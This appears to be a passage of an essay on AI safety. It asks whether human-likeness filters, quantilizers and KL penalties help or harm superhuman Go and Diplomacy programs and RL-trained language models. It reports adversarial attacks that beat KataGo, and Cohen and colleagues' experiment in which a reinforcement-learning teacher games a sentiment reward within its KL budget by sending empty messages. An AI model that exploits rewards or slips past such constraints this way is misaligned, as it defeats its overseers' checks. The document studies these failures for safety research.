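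### How far the cases can be trusted

| Case | Expert belief | What the program did | Complaint it drew | What was measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus, overbets | Huge bets are for bad players | Bet up to 20 times the pot | Improbable, disapproved of, risky | Won $14.70 a hand overall |
| Pluribus, limping | A mistake outside the small blind | Tried it, then dropped it | None; it confirmed the rule | Frequency in its strategy |
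| Pluribus, donk bets | A weak play | Used them far more than professionals | Improbable, disapproved of | Frequency; overall win rate |
| Diplodocus, Germany | Rely on armies | Built a navy and attacked Scandinavia | Improbable, risky | Average score over all powers |
| Diplodocus, England | Defend the home centres | Abandoned all of them, then returned | Disapproved of, risky | One game, as recalled by an expert |
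| AlphaZero, sacrifices | Expect a calculable return | Gave up material for long-term activity | Risky | 155 wins and 6 losses in 1,000 games |
| TD-Gammon, opening | Slot the 5 point | Split the rear checkers | Improbable, but safer | Tournament success and adoption |

People remember these cases because the play was striking and the program was strong. Dharna and colleagues set out to collect surprising behaviour, so we can't use their anecdotes to estimate how often a surprising move is good. Few people would retell the case of DORA, a program in the Diplomacy tournament that was trained without human data and averaged 13%, slightly below the 14% average. One blind reviewer called its opening as Russia "bonkers", and all three reviewers rated its play poorly. Their disapproval matched its results, and a filter built from their judgement might have helped it.

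Several details also depend on memory. In the interview, Brown recalls bets of around 100 times the pot ($10,000 into $100), while the written answers from 2017 give an upper limit of 20 times. Both could be right if the written range leaves out all-in bets, but people repeat the more vivid figure. Zijlstra's account is the only evidence for the English retreat, and he can't know how the game would have gone if Diplodocus had defended its homeland.

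Some of the gains may not last either. Brown and Sandholm note that programs defeated top players at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, but people learned to beat them with more experience. The German navy looks vulnerable in the same way, since a French player who has seen it before can attack the undefended border.

Most importantly, most of the measurements cover a whole program rather than the effect of particular moves. Libratus might have won $14 a hand without overbets, or $5, but nobody has played a match to find out. The program would have to be retrained without overbets first, because a strategy built around them would play badly if they were simply deleted.

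## How often departures from human practice are good

Collections of brilliant moves leave out most of the unusual moves that lost, but a filter's designer needs to know how unusual actions turn out on average compared with usual ones. Records of professional Go games allow something close to this comparison, because they contain millions of moves and KataGo can now score each one.

### Novel moves by professionals

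In 2023 Shin, Kim and colleagues, in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, scored more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each one, they had KataGo choose its own move in the same position and estimate the chance of winning after either choice. Their Decision Quality Index (DQI) is

DQI = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move),

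with both rates in percent. A professional whose move is 3 points worse than KataGo's scores 97. The shortfall from 100 is what a filter would cost, by KataGo's estimate, if it blocked KataGo's move and played the professional's instead.

The team defined a game's novel move as the first move that made the sequence so far different from every earlier game in the data, so a game has at most one. If the first nine moves had occurred before in that order but the first ten had not, move 10 was the novel move. The study covers only the first 60 moves of each game, which is enough because more than half of the novel moves came before move 10, and 99% of opening sequences had become new by move 21.

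The team then fitted a regression, which estimates how the index changes with several factors at once. The factors were whether the move came after the arrival of superhuman Go programs in 2016–17, whether it was novel, and whether it was both. The regression also allowed for differences between players and between move numbers. Leaving out those two adjustments, the result is

DQI = baseline + 0.598 × After − 0.608 × Novel + 0.515 × (After × Novel),

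where After and Novel are each 1 if the description applies and 0 if it doesn't. Adding up the terms gives the average score of each kind of move, relative to a familiar move in the earlier period:

| | Before superhuman AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar move | 0 | +0.598 |
| Novel move | −0.608 | +0.505 |
| Gap between them | −0.608 | −0.093 |

Before superhuman AI, departing from known sequences of moves was associated with a loss of about 0.6 percentage points in the chance of winning. Afterwards, the loss was less than a sixth of that, and the average novel move was half a percentage point better than the average familiar move had been before. The remaining loss is small but probably real, with a standard error of about 0.018 points if the estimates for the two periods are roughly independent.

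We can't tell from an average how many of the novel moves were good. The early gap of 0.6 points would appear if every novel move were slightly worse than a familiar one, but also if 97% were just as good and 3% lost 20 points each. In the second case, a filter that could recognise the 3% would provide all the benefit of filtering, and penalising the other novel moves would achieve nothing.

### What the figures imply for a filter

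If a designer knows only that a move is new, a fair penalty is the average shortfall of new moves. On these figures, that was 0.6 points before 2016 and 0.1 points afterwards, so a penalty set from the older games and never revised would have become more than six times too large. Even the older penalty is small enough that a new move rated 2 points above the best familiar one by a reliable program would still rank well ahead, whereas a hard filter against novelty would block it.

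A hard filter that allowed only moves with an exact precedent would soon block every move, since nearly every game is in unrecorded territory by move 21. A usable filter has to generalise from similar positions, as a likelihood filter does through its human prior. For such a filter, a novel move is one that people would find improbable, but this study counts even an obvious reply as novel if nobody had reached the position before. A shoulder hit as strange as Move 37, played at the same stage of a game, would almost certainly be classed as familiar, because the game's one novel move would already have occurred. The regression therefore measures the effect of leaving recorded openings, and is much weaker evidence about moves that people find improbable.

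It also leaves out how novel moves can benefit later games. Once someone plays a new sequence, later games that repeat it count as familiar, so some of the 0.598-point improvement in familiar moves may come from players copying recent novelties. A filter that blocked the first use of an idea would also have prevented those gains. Shin and colleagues leave open whether the rise in novelty caused the rise in quality.

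They did test whether players had merely memorised the programs' moves. About 40% of the human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the quality of the other 60% rose too. Quality also rose in moves 21 to 50, where players almost always face a new position, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's line. These tests don't rule out all copying, because a move that differs from KataGo's first choice could still be another program's first choice. But the gains later in the opening are hard to explain unless players also learned principles they could apply to new positions.

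Human practice has been changing, and a human prior reflects the years it learned from. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly the fates of different groups and contested areas on the board depend on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This interdependence began to rise faster after 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled above its old level. The paper also cites earlier research in which players who had learned from AI converged on fewer patterns. A prior built from games played before 2016 would flag some moves that are now ordinary. One built from recent games would flag fewer, but it would also be a less independent check, because the players it imitates have studied with programs like the one it is supposed to check.

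Even a perfect study of human novelty would be an uncertain guide to how good a machine's new moves are. Before 2016, a professional might leave a known opening to surprise an opponent or by mistake, and had no superhuman program to test the new move. A program finds its new moves by search, which should make them better on average, but a search that compares hundreds of moves also tends to pick the ones it overrates. The quality index can't show which effect is larger, because any move KataGo chooses scores 100 by definition, even if it is a blunder.

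### The self-taught network

Game results don't have this circularity. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) compared two neural networks of the same design. One learned to predict the moves in human games. The other belonged to AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. AlphaGo Zero ran a search before each move, and training adjusted the network to match the search's choices and to predict the winner. The team added random noise to the network's move probabilities at the start of each search so that the program might try any move, rather than settle too early on moves it already favored.

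They then tested the networks on professional games that neither had trained on. They also tested a larger version of AlphaGo Zero, which had trained for 40 days. The first column below shows how often the network's top-ranked move matched the professional's, and the second shows its average squared error in predicting the winner.

| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
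|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, larger network, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The self-taught network was worse at predicting what professionals would play but better at predicting which of them would win. (A sentence in the paper's main text reverses the second comparison, but the published prediction errors clearly show that the self-taught network was better.) With search added to each network, the self-taught program overtook the human-trained one in playing strength within its first 24 hours of training, even though its network matched human moves less closely.

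However, the two networks' rates of agreement with professionals differed by only about 5 percentage points. Even the network trained to imitate people did not predict the professional's move in 46% of positions, so a filter that allowed only the most likely human move would block a large share of professionals' own moves. A filter with a lower probability cut-off would allow most of a self-taught program's moves, and any harm to its play would come from the few it blocked. Further training did not make the program look less human either. The larger network agreed with professionals slightly more often, although its size may explain the difference.

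AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered several of the corner sequences that professionals use, before favouring new variations in some cases. Like Pluribus's abandonment of limping, this is evidence for the conventions it kept, because the program had no way to copy them.

The more famous results are weaker evidence about the effect of human data. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. But in the team's tests, improvements in network design added about 1,200 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, so much of the 100–0 score may come from the better design. A version trained for 40 days beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same design and was first trained on human games, but it also had hand-made input features, so human data wasn't the only difference.

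Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games. Learning from people first did not limit it to human level, because later training could override what it had learned. The case against the human prior is much stronger for a filter that stays fixed, because the program cannot correct the filter's mistakes. Correction is also unusually easy and safe in Go, since each of the 4.9 million practice games had a clear winner and harmed nobody.

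### Programs that stay close to people

The results from Diplomacy favour the human prior. In Go, a program that can withstand the best replies has little need to know who its opponent is. In Diplomacy, the value of an order depends on what six other players will do. A program that has practised only with copies of itself learns conventions that work among the copies but can fail with human players.

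*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced piKL, a planning method that seeks a high score while penalizing departures from a model of human play. In Diplomacy, it predicted human moves about as well as pure imitation did and played much better. In chess and Go, a search with a similar penalty predicted human moves better than pure imitation did and also played better. These comparisons show that search can strengthen an imitator while keeping it human-like, but not that the penalty would help a program that was already superhuman without it.

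Bakhtin and colleagues trained Diplodocus with an extended version of piKL. When planning, the program models players as ranging from close imitators of people to players who mostly pursue points, so it practises against opponents who behave somewhat like humans. In the tournament with human players, both versions of Diplodocus scored about twice as much as DORA, the program trained without human data. The programs also plan in different ways, so human data may not account for the whole gap.

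The penalty did not remove Diplodocus's surprising strategies, such as the German navy. The human model helped the program predict other players, and the program could still choose an unusual plan if it scored well enough despite the penalty. A filter added to the finished program would use the same model only to restrict its moves. Diplodocus's results are therefore good evidence for giving a system a model of the people around it, but much weaker evidence for making the system behave like them.

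### Blunders that a person would see

Human judgement can also be right about a Go position. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, called an adversary, solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query its network to see how KataGo would respond to any position.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. The team then added a hard filter that forbade KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

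KataGo is a rare case in which we can estimate how much a hard filter weakened play. The filtered version won 456 of 1,000 games against the unfiltered version without search, and 461 of 1,000 with search. The paper describes the two versions as about equally strong. If there were no draws, however, both totals are more than two standard errors below 500, so the filter probably lowered the win rate by about 4 percentage points. That makes the filter worth using only against opponents who know the passing trick.

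The team then attacked the filtered program with a second adversary, which found a deeper weakness. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. The adversary is otherwise so weak that human amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program. He also won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start.

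KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. By May 2023 the original adversary had lost all 50 of its games against a new network, but after further training it won 47% of them. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, continued the contest against later networks, and *Beyond the Board*, a summary of that research by the nonprofit FAR.AI, adds a result with more search. The adversaries in the table are successive versions of the ring attack:

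| KataGo network | Simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the new training | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, before the new training | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

More search helps, but it isn't a practical fix. KataGo still lost most of its games when it ran ten million simulations per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

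Tseng and colleagues also trained KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. A new adversary then beat the retrained program in 81% of games at 512 simulations per move, but in only 4% at 4,096. Next they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, the type behind most language models, and that program lost 78% of games at 65,536 simulations. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that a network mixing the two types significantly reduced the attack's average success rate from 70.44%. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any one known attack is easy, but that new attacks keep succeeding.

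The situation in 2026 is similar, according to Nate Morse, an American Go teacher whom Frank Lantz interviewed for the blog Donkeyspace. Morse said the best-known ring attacks no longer work because KataGo has trained on them. He believes many other weaknesses exist, though people may find them harder to understand.

A competent player watching the game would probably have told KataGo to rescue the ring, but an automatic likelihood filter might have missed the danger. KataGo's mistake was to play elsewhere when the ring needed rescuing, and a move elsewhere can look normal. The filter's human prior would also be a neural network, and Tseng and colleagues could not rule out that deep learning in general causes the weakness, so the prior could fail in a position where a person would not.

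Heeding the person's objection would also have barely lowered KataGo's estimated chance of winning. Suppose the estimate is 99.4% if it plays elsewhere and 99.1% if it rescues the ring. A soft filter that deducts one percentage point for a human objection would lower the first figure to 98.4%, so KataGo would rescue the ring and save the game. When a program wrongly rates all its options as winning, its estimates for them differ little, so even a small penalty can change its move.

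### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

Morse says Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo in July 2026 without any such trick. Shin started each of the three games with two extra stones, a lead 观察者网 put at 18.5 points in the deciding game. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), KataGo was also limited to 20 seconds per move and could not think during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours per game. Morse adds that the organisers had turned down some of the settings that make KataGo more aggressive in handicap games.

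Professionals still expected KataGo to win. Morse estimates that FineArt, another leading program, wins about 90% of its casual two-stone games against professionals. If Shin had a 10% chance of winning each game, his chance of winning at least two out of three would have been 2.8%. His chances were probably better than that, because the games allowed more thinking time, KataGo used milder settings, and Shin is well ahead of other professionals.

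KataGo opened the first game with an approach move so odd that Shin thought it was trying to exploit human weaknesses. Shin played too defensively, then attacked to make up for it, and eventually resigned. The game lasted 245 moves (이, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*). The move may have helped KataGo more against Shin than its value on the board alone would have, as Move 37 perhaps helped AlphaGo against Lee.

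For the second game, Shin chose a long, complicated opening sequence that fills a whole corner. KataGo evaluates positions as if its opponent had to work out such a sequence during the game, but Shin had memorised KataGo's own answers. The sequence also left KataGo less space to catch up. 천 (2026) reported in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* that Shin won by 4.5 points and became the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game.

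In the third game Shin avoided fights and won by 11.5 points, giving up 7 points of the original 18.5-point lead. Morse thinks Shin gave up much of this deliberately, to keep the board simple. Such caution made sense for a player who began with a 99% chance of winning. In an even game against KataGo, giving away 7 points would almost certainly lose. Similarly, a conservative filter does little harm when the system already has a comfortable margin, but a great deal when the system needs the best available action.

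Morse thought Shin calculated sequences of moves better than KataGo in all three games, but judged less accurately which of the resulting positions was best. This fits the 2016 match, where AlphaGo judged a quiet position well at Move 37 and miscalculated around Lee's move 78. Three handicap games are too little data to show how large either advantage is.

### When to listen to the human

Suppose that a program and a person each estimate the value of a move. The program's typical error is *p*, the person's is *h*, and their errors are independent. The most accurate weighted average of the two gives the person's estimate a weight of

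p² / (p² + h²).

In a quiet Go position, the program might typically be wrong by 1 percentage point and the person by 5. The person's opinion should then get a weight of about 4%, and a filter that gives it much more will usually make play worse. In a ring position, the program might be wrong by 60 points and the person by 10, so the person's weight rises to 97%. These error sizes are invented, but the real ones evidently differ by position, so no single weight is right for both. If the person learned from the same program, their errors will overlap, and the person's agreement should count for less than the formula implies.

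It is hard to tell which kind of position the program is in, because KataGo was as confident in the ring games as in games it was really winning. The reason for a human objection can help. The objection to Move 37 was that good players don't make that move on the fifth line. In the ring games, a person could point to a particular group of stones and show how the opponent would capture it. An objection that predicts a specific loss may still be wrong, but someone can check it by playing out the moves, and it deserves more weight than one based on custom.

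## Filters that score how human an action is

A likelihood filter penalizes an action only because humans would be unlikely to take it. How much this matters depends on how the designer turns the filter's score into a decision, and one Go position is enough to compare four methods. The human prior gives a surprising move a probability of 0.0001, the figure DeepMind quoted for Move 37, and gives the best conventional move 0.3. The surprising move is more likely to win, and blocking it in favor of the conventional move lowers the chance of winning by an amount D.

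### Cut-offs and shortlists

A cut-off filter blocks every move whose prior is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.001, it blocks the surprising move whether D is 0.2 or 100 percentage points.

In exchange, the designer gets a guarantee that the program can't choose any move more than 1,000 times as often as people would, because people would play each permitted move at least one time in a thousand. If human play in this position carries a one-in-a-million risk of some disaster, the program's choice carries a risk of at most one in a thousand.

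A shortlist keeps the k most likely human moves, so it blocks a surprising move if at least k others are more likely. A move with a 1-in-10,000 chance of being played might rank fourth when nearly everyone would make the same forced reply, but fiftieth in an open position. A shortlist therefore sets no fixed limit on how unlikely an allowed move can be.

*Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015) describes Darkforest, a Go program that pruned its search this way. A network trained to predict human moves ranked the candidates, and the search took them in order until their probabilities added up to more than 0.8 or the list was full. The 0.8 rule alone would exclude the surprising move. A Go board has 361 points, so moves with a probability of 0.0001 or less make up under 4% of the total, and the sum passes 0.8 before the search reaches any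 of them.

Shorter lists made Darkforest stronger. The table shows how often two versions, searching 1,000 simulations per move, beat their own network playing without search:

| Longest list allowed | Weakest network | Strongest network |
|---|---|---|
| 20 moves | 84.8% | 62.8% |
| 5 moves | 89.6% | 68.4% |
| 3 moves | 91.6% | 79.2% |

With the strongest network, the program's win rate against Pachi also rose, from 95.2% when the search considered 20 moves to 99.2% when it considered three. Spreading a thousand simulations over 20 moves leaves about 50 for each. Tian and Zhu explain that the network's top moves were very good and that the search did better by looking deeply into a few of them.

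The shortlist of the three or five most likely moves sometimes left out the one that would save a group of stones or capture the opponent's, and the program might then play pointlessly elsewhere. On the public Go server, the team widened the list from three moves to five after move 140 to give the search more choice. Darkforest reached 5 dan there, a strong amateur rank. It had much to gain from the shortlist because its network had learned from the games of much stronger professionals and it had little time to search. A superhuman program with a larger search has less to gain from such a list, which can still exclude good moves.

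### Quantilizers

A quantilizer chooses at random among the better things a person might do. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety. To build one for the Go position, sort the moves by estimated value, best first, and go down the list until their human probabilities add up to a chosen fraction q. Discard the rest and draw one of the kept moves in proportion to its human probability. The kept probabilities sum to q, so dividing each by q makes them sum to 1. If p(a) is a move's human prior and Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of playing it, then

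Q(a) ≤ p(a) / q.

The program plays the surprising move with probability at most 0.0001/q, and with exactly that probability if the move ranks first and q is at least 0.0001. It then plays the move an average of once in a thousand tries at q = 0.1 and once in a hundred at q = 0.01. Once the move ranks first, increasing D doesn't change these probabilities.

The same inequality limits harm. Let h(a) be the harm that a move does, which is never negative and which the program's estimates may have missed completely. Then

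expected harm = Σ Q(a) h(a) ≤ Σ p(a) h(a) / q = (1/q) × expected harm of human play.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that a 0.1-quantilizer does at most 10 times as much harm, on average, as actions drawn from the human distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much. The designer needs to know only that people seldom do much harm, not which actions are harmful.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy gets more value under the same ceiling. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* explains this result. If no move's probability may exceed p(a)/q, the best strategy is to give the highest-value moves their maximum probability until the total reaches 1, which is what a quantilizer does. The cut-off at 0.001 and a quantilizer with q = 0.001 both limit harm to 1,000 times the human level, but only the quantilizer ever plays the surprising move, and it does so 10% of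 the time.

The guarantee weakens badly over a series of decisions. Suppose a program quantilizes each of its 75 moves in a game with q = 0.5. A particular sequence of moves can then be 2^75 (about 4 × 10^22) times as likely as in human play, so the ceiling on harm that builds up over a game is useless. Quantilizing over plans for the whole game restores the ceiling of 1/q, but a single 1-in-10,000 move makes an otherwise ordinary plan about that rare. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and in settings where normal human actions often turn out very well or very badly.

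The proof also assumes that any effects the program's estimates miss can only be bad. According to *when to use quantilization*, if those effects could be good or bad without limit, only pure imitation would guarantee anything. Anyone who expects unexplained benefits from novel actions does not share the proof's assumption.

### Penalties on distance from the prior

The most common method in AI training is a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. If the program plays each move with probability π(a), its KL divergence from the human prior is the average of ln(π(a)/p(a)) over the moves it plays. The unit is the nat. Playing the surprising move with certainty costs ln(10,000), or 9.2 nats. The program chooses its probabilities to maximise

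average value − λ × KL divergence,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives this objective, with β for λ, as the usual way to stop a language model from exploiting errors in a learned reward. The reference there is often the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The piKL method for Diplomacy penalises distance from human play in the same way.

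The solution has a simple form:

π(a) = p(a) × exp(V(a)/λ) / Z,

where V(a) is the move's value and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Any other policy scores lower by λ times its own divergence from this one, and a divergence is never negative, so this policy is the best. Comparing the two moves gives

π(surprising) / π(conventional) = (0.0001 / 0.3) × exp(D/λ) = exp(D/λ) / 3,000.

The surprising move ties when its advantage, D, equals λ ln 3,000, or about 8λ. If λ is 1 percentage point of win probability, the move needs an advantage of about 8 points. A move ten times rarer would need only 2.3 points more, because the penalty grows with the logarithm of rarity.

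The next table shows how likely the program is to play the surprising move under each filter when that move is 0.2, 2 or 13 points better than the conventional one. The figures are for a case where every other move is as good as the conventional one and the program is free to play the best move the cut-off allows.

| Filter | D = 0.2 | D = 2 | D = 13 | Most harm, relative to human play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
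| Cut-off at 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 times |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10 times |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 100 times |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.001 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 1,000 times |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.1 points | 0.07% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | no useful limit |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.5 points | 0.015% | 0.5% | over 99.9% | no useful limit |
| KL penalty, λ = 1 point | 0.012% | 0.07% | 98% | no useful limit |
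| KL penalty, λ = 2 points | 0.011% | 0.03% | 6% | no useful limit |

The KL penalty looks by far the best for keeping valuable novelty. At λ = 1 point, a policy with this penalty nearly always plays the move worth 13 points. It almost never plays the one worth 0.2 points, but the loss from skipping that move is small.

But D in the formulas is the program's estimate. If the program overrates a losing move by 13 points, as KataGo overrated its moves in the ring positions, it plays that move 98% of the time under the penalty with λ = 1 point. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 plays the blunder 1% of the time, the same rate at which it plays a brilliant move. None of these filters can distinguish a real discovery from a mistake with the same estimated advantage, so each percentage in the table applies to both.

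The KL penalty puts no useful ceiling on how much one move's probability can grow relative to another's, because exp(V/λ) can be enormous. With values between 0 and 1 and λ = 0.01, the factor can reach e^100. A limit on the KL divergence restricts harm, but loosely. A program that stays within 1 nat of the prior can raise the chance of a one-in-a-million disaster to nearly 10% by using all of its allowed divergence on that outcome. A quantilizer with q = 0.37 also stays within 1 nat, but it keeps the chance below three in a million. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which studies language models trained against a faulty answer-checker, similarly finds that a KL penalty limits how much the model changes but not in which direction.

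### Bad behaviour close to an imitator

All of these guarantees compare the program with the human prior, a model of people that can be wrong about them. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that these errors make the KL penalty fail in the situations where safety matters most. The paper assumes that the reward is imperfect and that nearly maximizing it is therefore often bad.

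Suppose people would never take some action. An imitator trained only on examples of their behaviour can't rule the action out, so it gives the action a small probability. A system that matches the imitator's probabilities then has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people themselves. This can happen because training the imitator to cover what people do doesn't make it exclude everything they would refuse to do.

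The main theorem extends this to new situations. Cohen and colleagues consider an idealised imitator that weighs every computer program as an explanation of the human data and gives shorter ones more weight. One such program behaves like a person until some event first occurs, then does whatever earns the most reward. Until the event, it makes the same predictions as the ordinary explanation, so no amount of earlier data can distinguish the two. It starts out less likely only because it needs extra code to describe the event and the reward. A system can therefore wait for the event and then get near-maximal reward, with a KL divergence from the imitator that depends mainly on the length of that code. As data accumulates, the simple events will already have happened and the code must describe a more complex one, but it lengthens so slowly that the safe KL limit hardly rises.

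The experiment used the language model Mixtral-8x7B as both the imitator and the student in a written conversation. A second copy, trained by reinforcement learning, played the teacher and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The researchers gave the teacher a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

The teacher learned to send empty messages, which tended to draw empty replies that the sentiment scorer rated as neutral, worth 0.5 out of 1. Falling silent used a lot of the teacher's budget at first, but once both sides had been silent for a few turns, the imitator itself predicted more silence, and continuing used almost none. With 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more rewarded turns. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the untrained model's transcripts to the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time, and to the 10-nat teacher's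 85% of the time. The teacher sent empty messages at least as often in longer conversations with the same total budget.

A designer must allow a budget of about 10 nats for an AI to play one 1-in-10,000 move, such as Move 37 in Go, with certainty. The same budget was enough for an AI teacher to spoil most of a conversation in a way that the researchers think fewer than one in 22,000 human teachers would.

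Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any explanation of the human data that is still plausible. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and the remainder is the chance that the imitator asks a person for help. With high probability, requiring a system to stay close to this imitator is at least as strict as requiring it to stay close to the people themselves. Nobody yet knows how to compute the imitator at a practical scale. It would also penalise the surprising Go move more than any filter in the table except the cut-off, since it would block the move if even one plausible model of human play ruled it out. Cohen and colleagues concede that keeping a system from radically inhuman behaviour could limit a superhuman intelligence, and they aim for a system that is "decently-superhuman" and not catastrophic.

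Readers on LessWrong made the same point in a thread also titled *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. One objected that the plan works only until someone wants the AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another argued that people can judge results in more situations than they can judge methods. For example, they might happily reward a won chess game or a cure for malaria that involved steps they would never have taken. A third doubted that imitation is a weaker guide than reward, because anyone who can extend past rewards to a new situation can probably extend normal behaviour to it too.

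The theorem is harder to apply than the experiment because its imitator is far more open-minded than any real network. The paper states that its experiment confirms only part of the argument. Silence was a simple behaviour that earned a high reward, but the experiment doesn't show that high-reward behaviour is generally simple. It does show that a small total divergence can hide a complete change of behaviour, because almost all of the divergence occurs in the first few steps.

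### What language models learn under a penalty

Developers now use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to train language models to reason. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more probable. The standard version includes a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. If this penalty worked like the filters above, training would make the model produce its existing solutions more reliably but rarely give it new ones.

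Researchers test this by letting each model try a problem many times and measuring pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k tries. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that trained models scored higher at k = 1 but that the starting models overtook them as k grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) likewise found that more questions lost their verified solutions through training than gained one.

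Removing the KL penalty didn't by itself change this. One model Yue and colleagues tested came from DAPO, a training system whose developers had argued for dropping the penalty. The model began nearly 30% ahead of its starting model, but the starting model still overtook it at large k.

Sampling explains much of this. Training can only reward an answer that the model writes. If a solution has a probability of 0.0001 and the model writes 16 answers each time it is given the problem, the solution appears about once every 625 times. AlphaGo's search gave neglected moves a growing bonus until it tried them, but the basic training method for language models has no such bonus. The starting model therefore acts as a likelihood filter even when λ is zero.

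In other experiments, models did find new solutions. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch on an invented grammar, so they knew everything it had seen. Its task was to reduce a string to a single symbol, and it had practised only one-step reductions. The hard problems needed more single steps than its length limit allowed. The starting model failed all 1,024 tries at each of the hardest 32 problems. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 tries.

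The researchers could check every step, and they saw that the model had joined familiar reductions into valid shortcuts and reused them. These shortcuts became more common than single steps about 12,500 rounds into training. A rival method that copied the model's own successful attempts learned faster at first but levelled off, partly because it also copied invalid steps in those attempts. Reinforcement learning made invalid steps less likely by comparing successes with failures on the same problem. The researchers got a similar result with Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, on simplifying logic circuits.

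The other results from 2026 are mixed. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a starting model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 tries and the trained one solved 19, so the team cancelled a longer training run. Cancelling was a reasonable budget decision, but the result is weak evidence about other models. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) found that ordinary training left the model slightly behind the starting model at 256 tries on average, while training on problems near the edge of the model's ability surpassed it. *KARL* (2026) reports an agent that did better with two attempts than its starting model with 16, though 16 is too few to show that the starting model would never have matched it.

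The disagreement is partly about what counts as new. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines an expansion as solving a problem that the starting model could not solve in any number of tries. Yue and colleagues point out that even random text would contain the answer given an astronomical number of tries, so this test is almost impossible to pass. A solution that turns up once in a billion tries has no practical use, so training that makes it routine gives the user something new.

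Some developers keep the penalty but change its reference point. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 16,000 GPU-hours with a very small penalty, λ = 0.0001. As the model moved away from its starting point, the penalty began to dominate training and progress slowed. The team then replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model and continued training. Scores rose by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles, although part of the gain on puzzles came from learning to put answers in the required format. Each reset also restarted the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network, so it is unclear how much the new reference contributed.

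If training converges before each reset, n rounds under the KL penalty multiply the prior by exp(V/λ) n times, which is the same as one round with λ/n. With λ = 2 points, the surprising Go move needs an advantage of 16 points after one round and 4 points after four. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resets with a penalty that shrank on this schedule, and the resets did better. It suggests that they kept the model near behaviour that the reward model scored well in the previous round. After a few resets, however, the reference is the system's own recent behaviour, and staying close to it no longer means staying close to human behaviour.

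A weaker penalty is also not always better for novelty. When NVIDIA's team removed it from the standard method, the model's answers soon became much less varied, and a penalty of 0.0001 helped prevent this. A model that has settled on one way of answering no longer produces the rare attempts that training could reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related benefit. When the checker only marks answers right or wrong, many different policies can earn the full reward, and the penalty favors those closest to the starting model.

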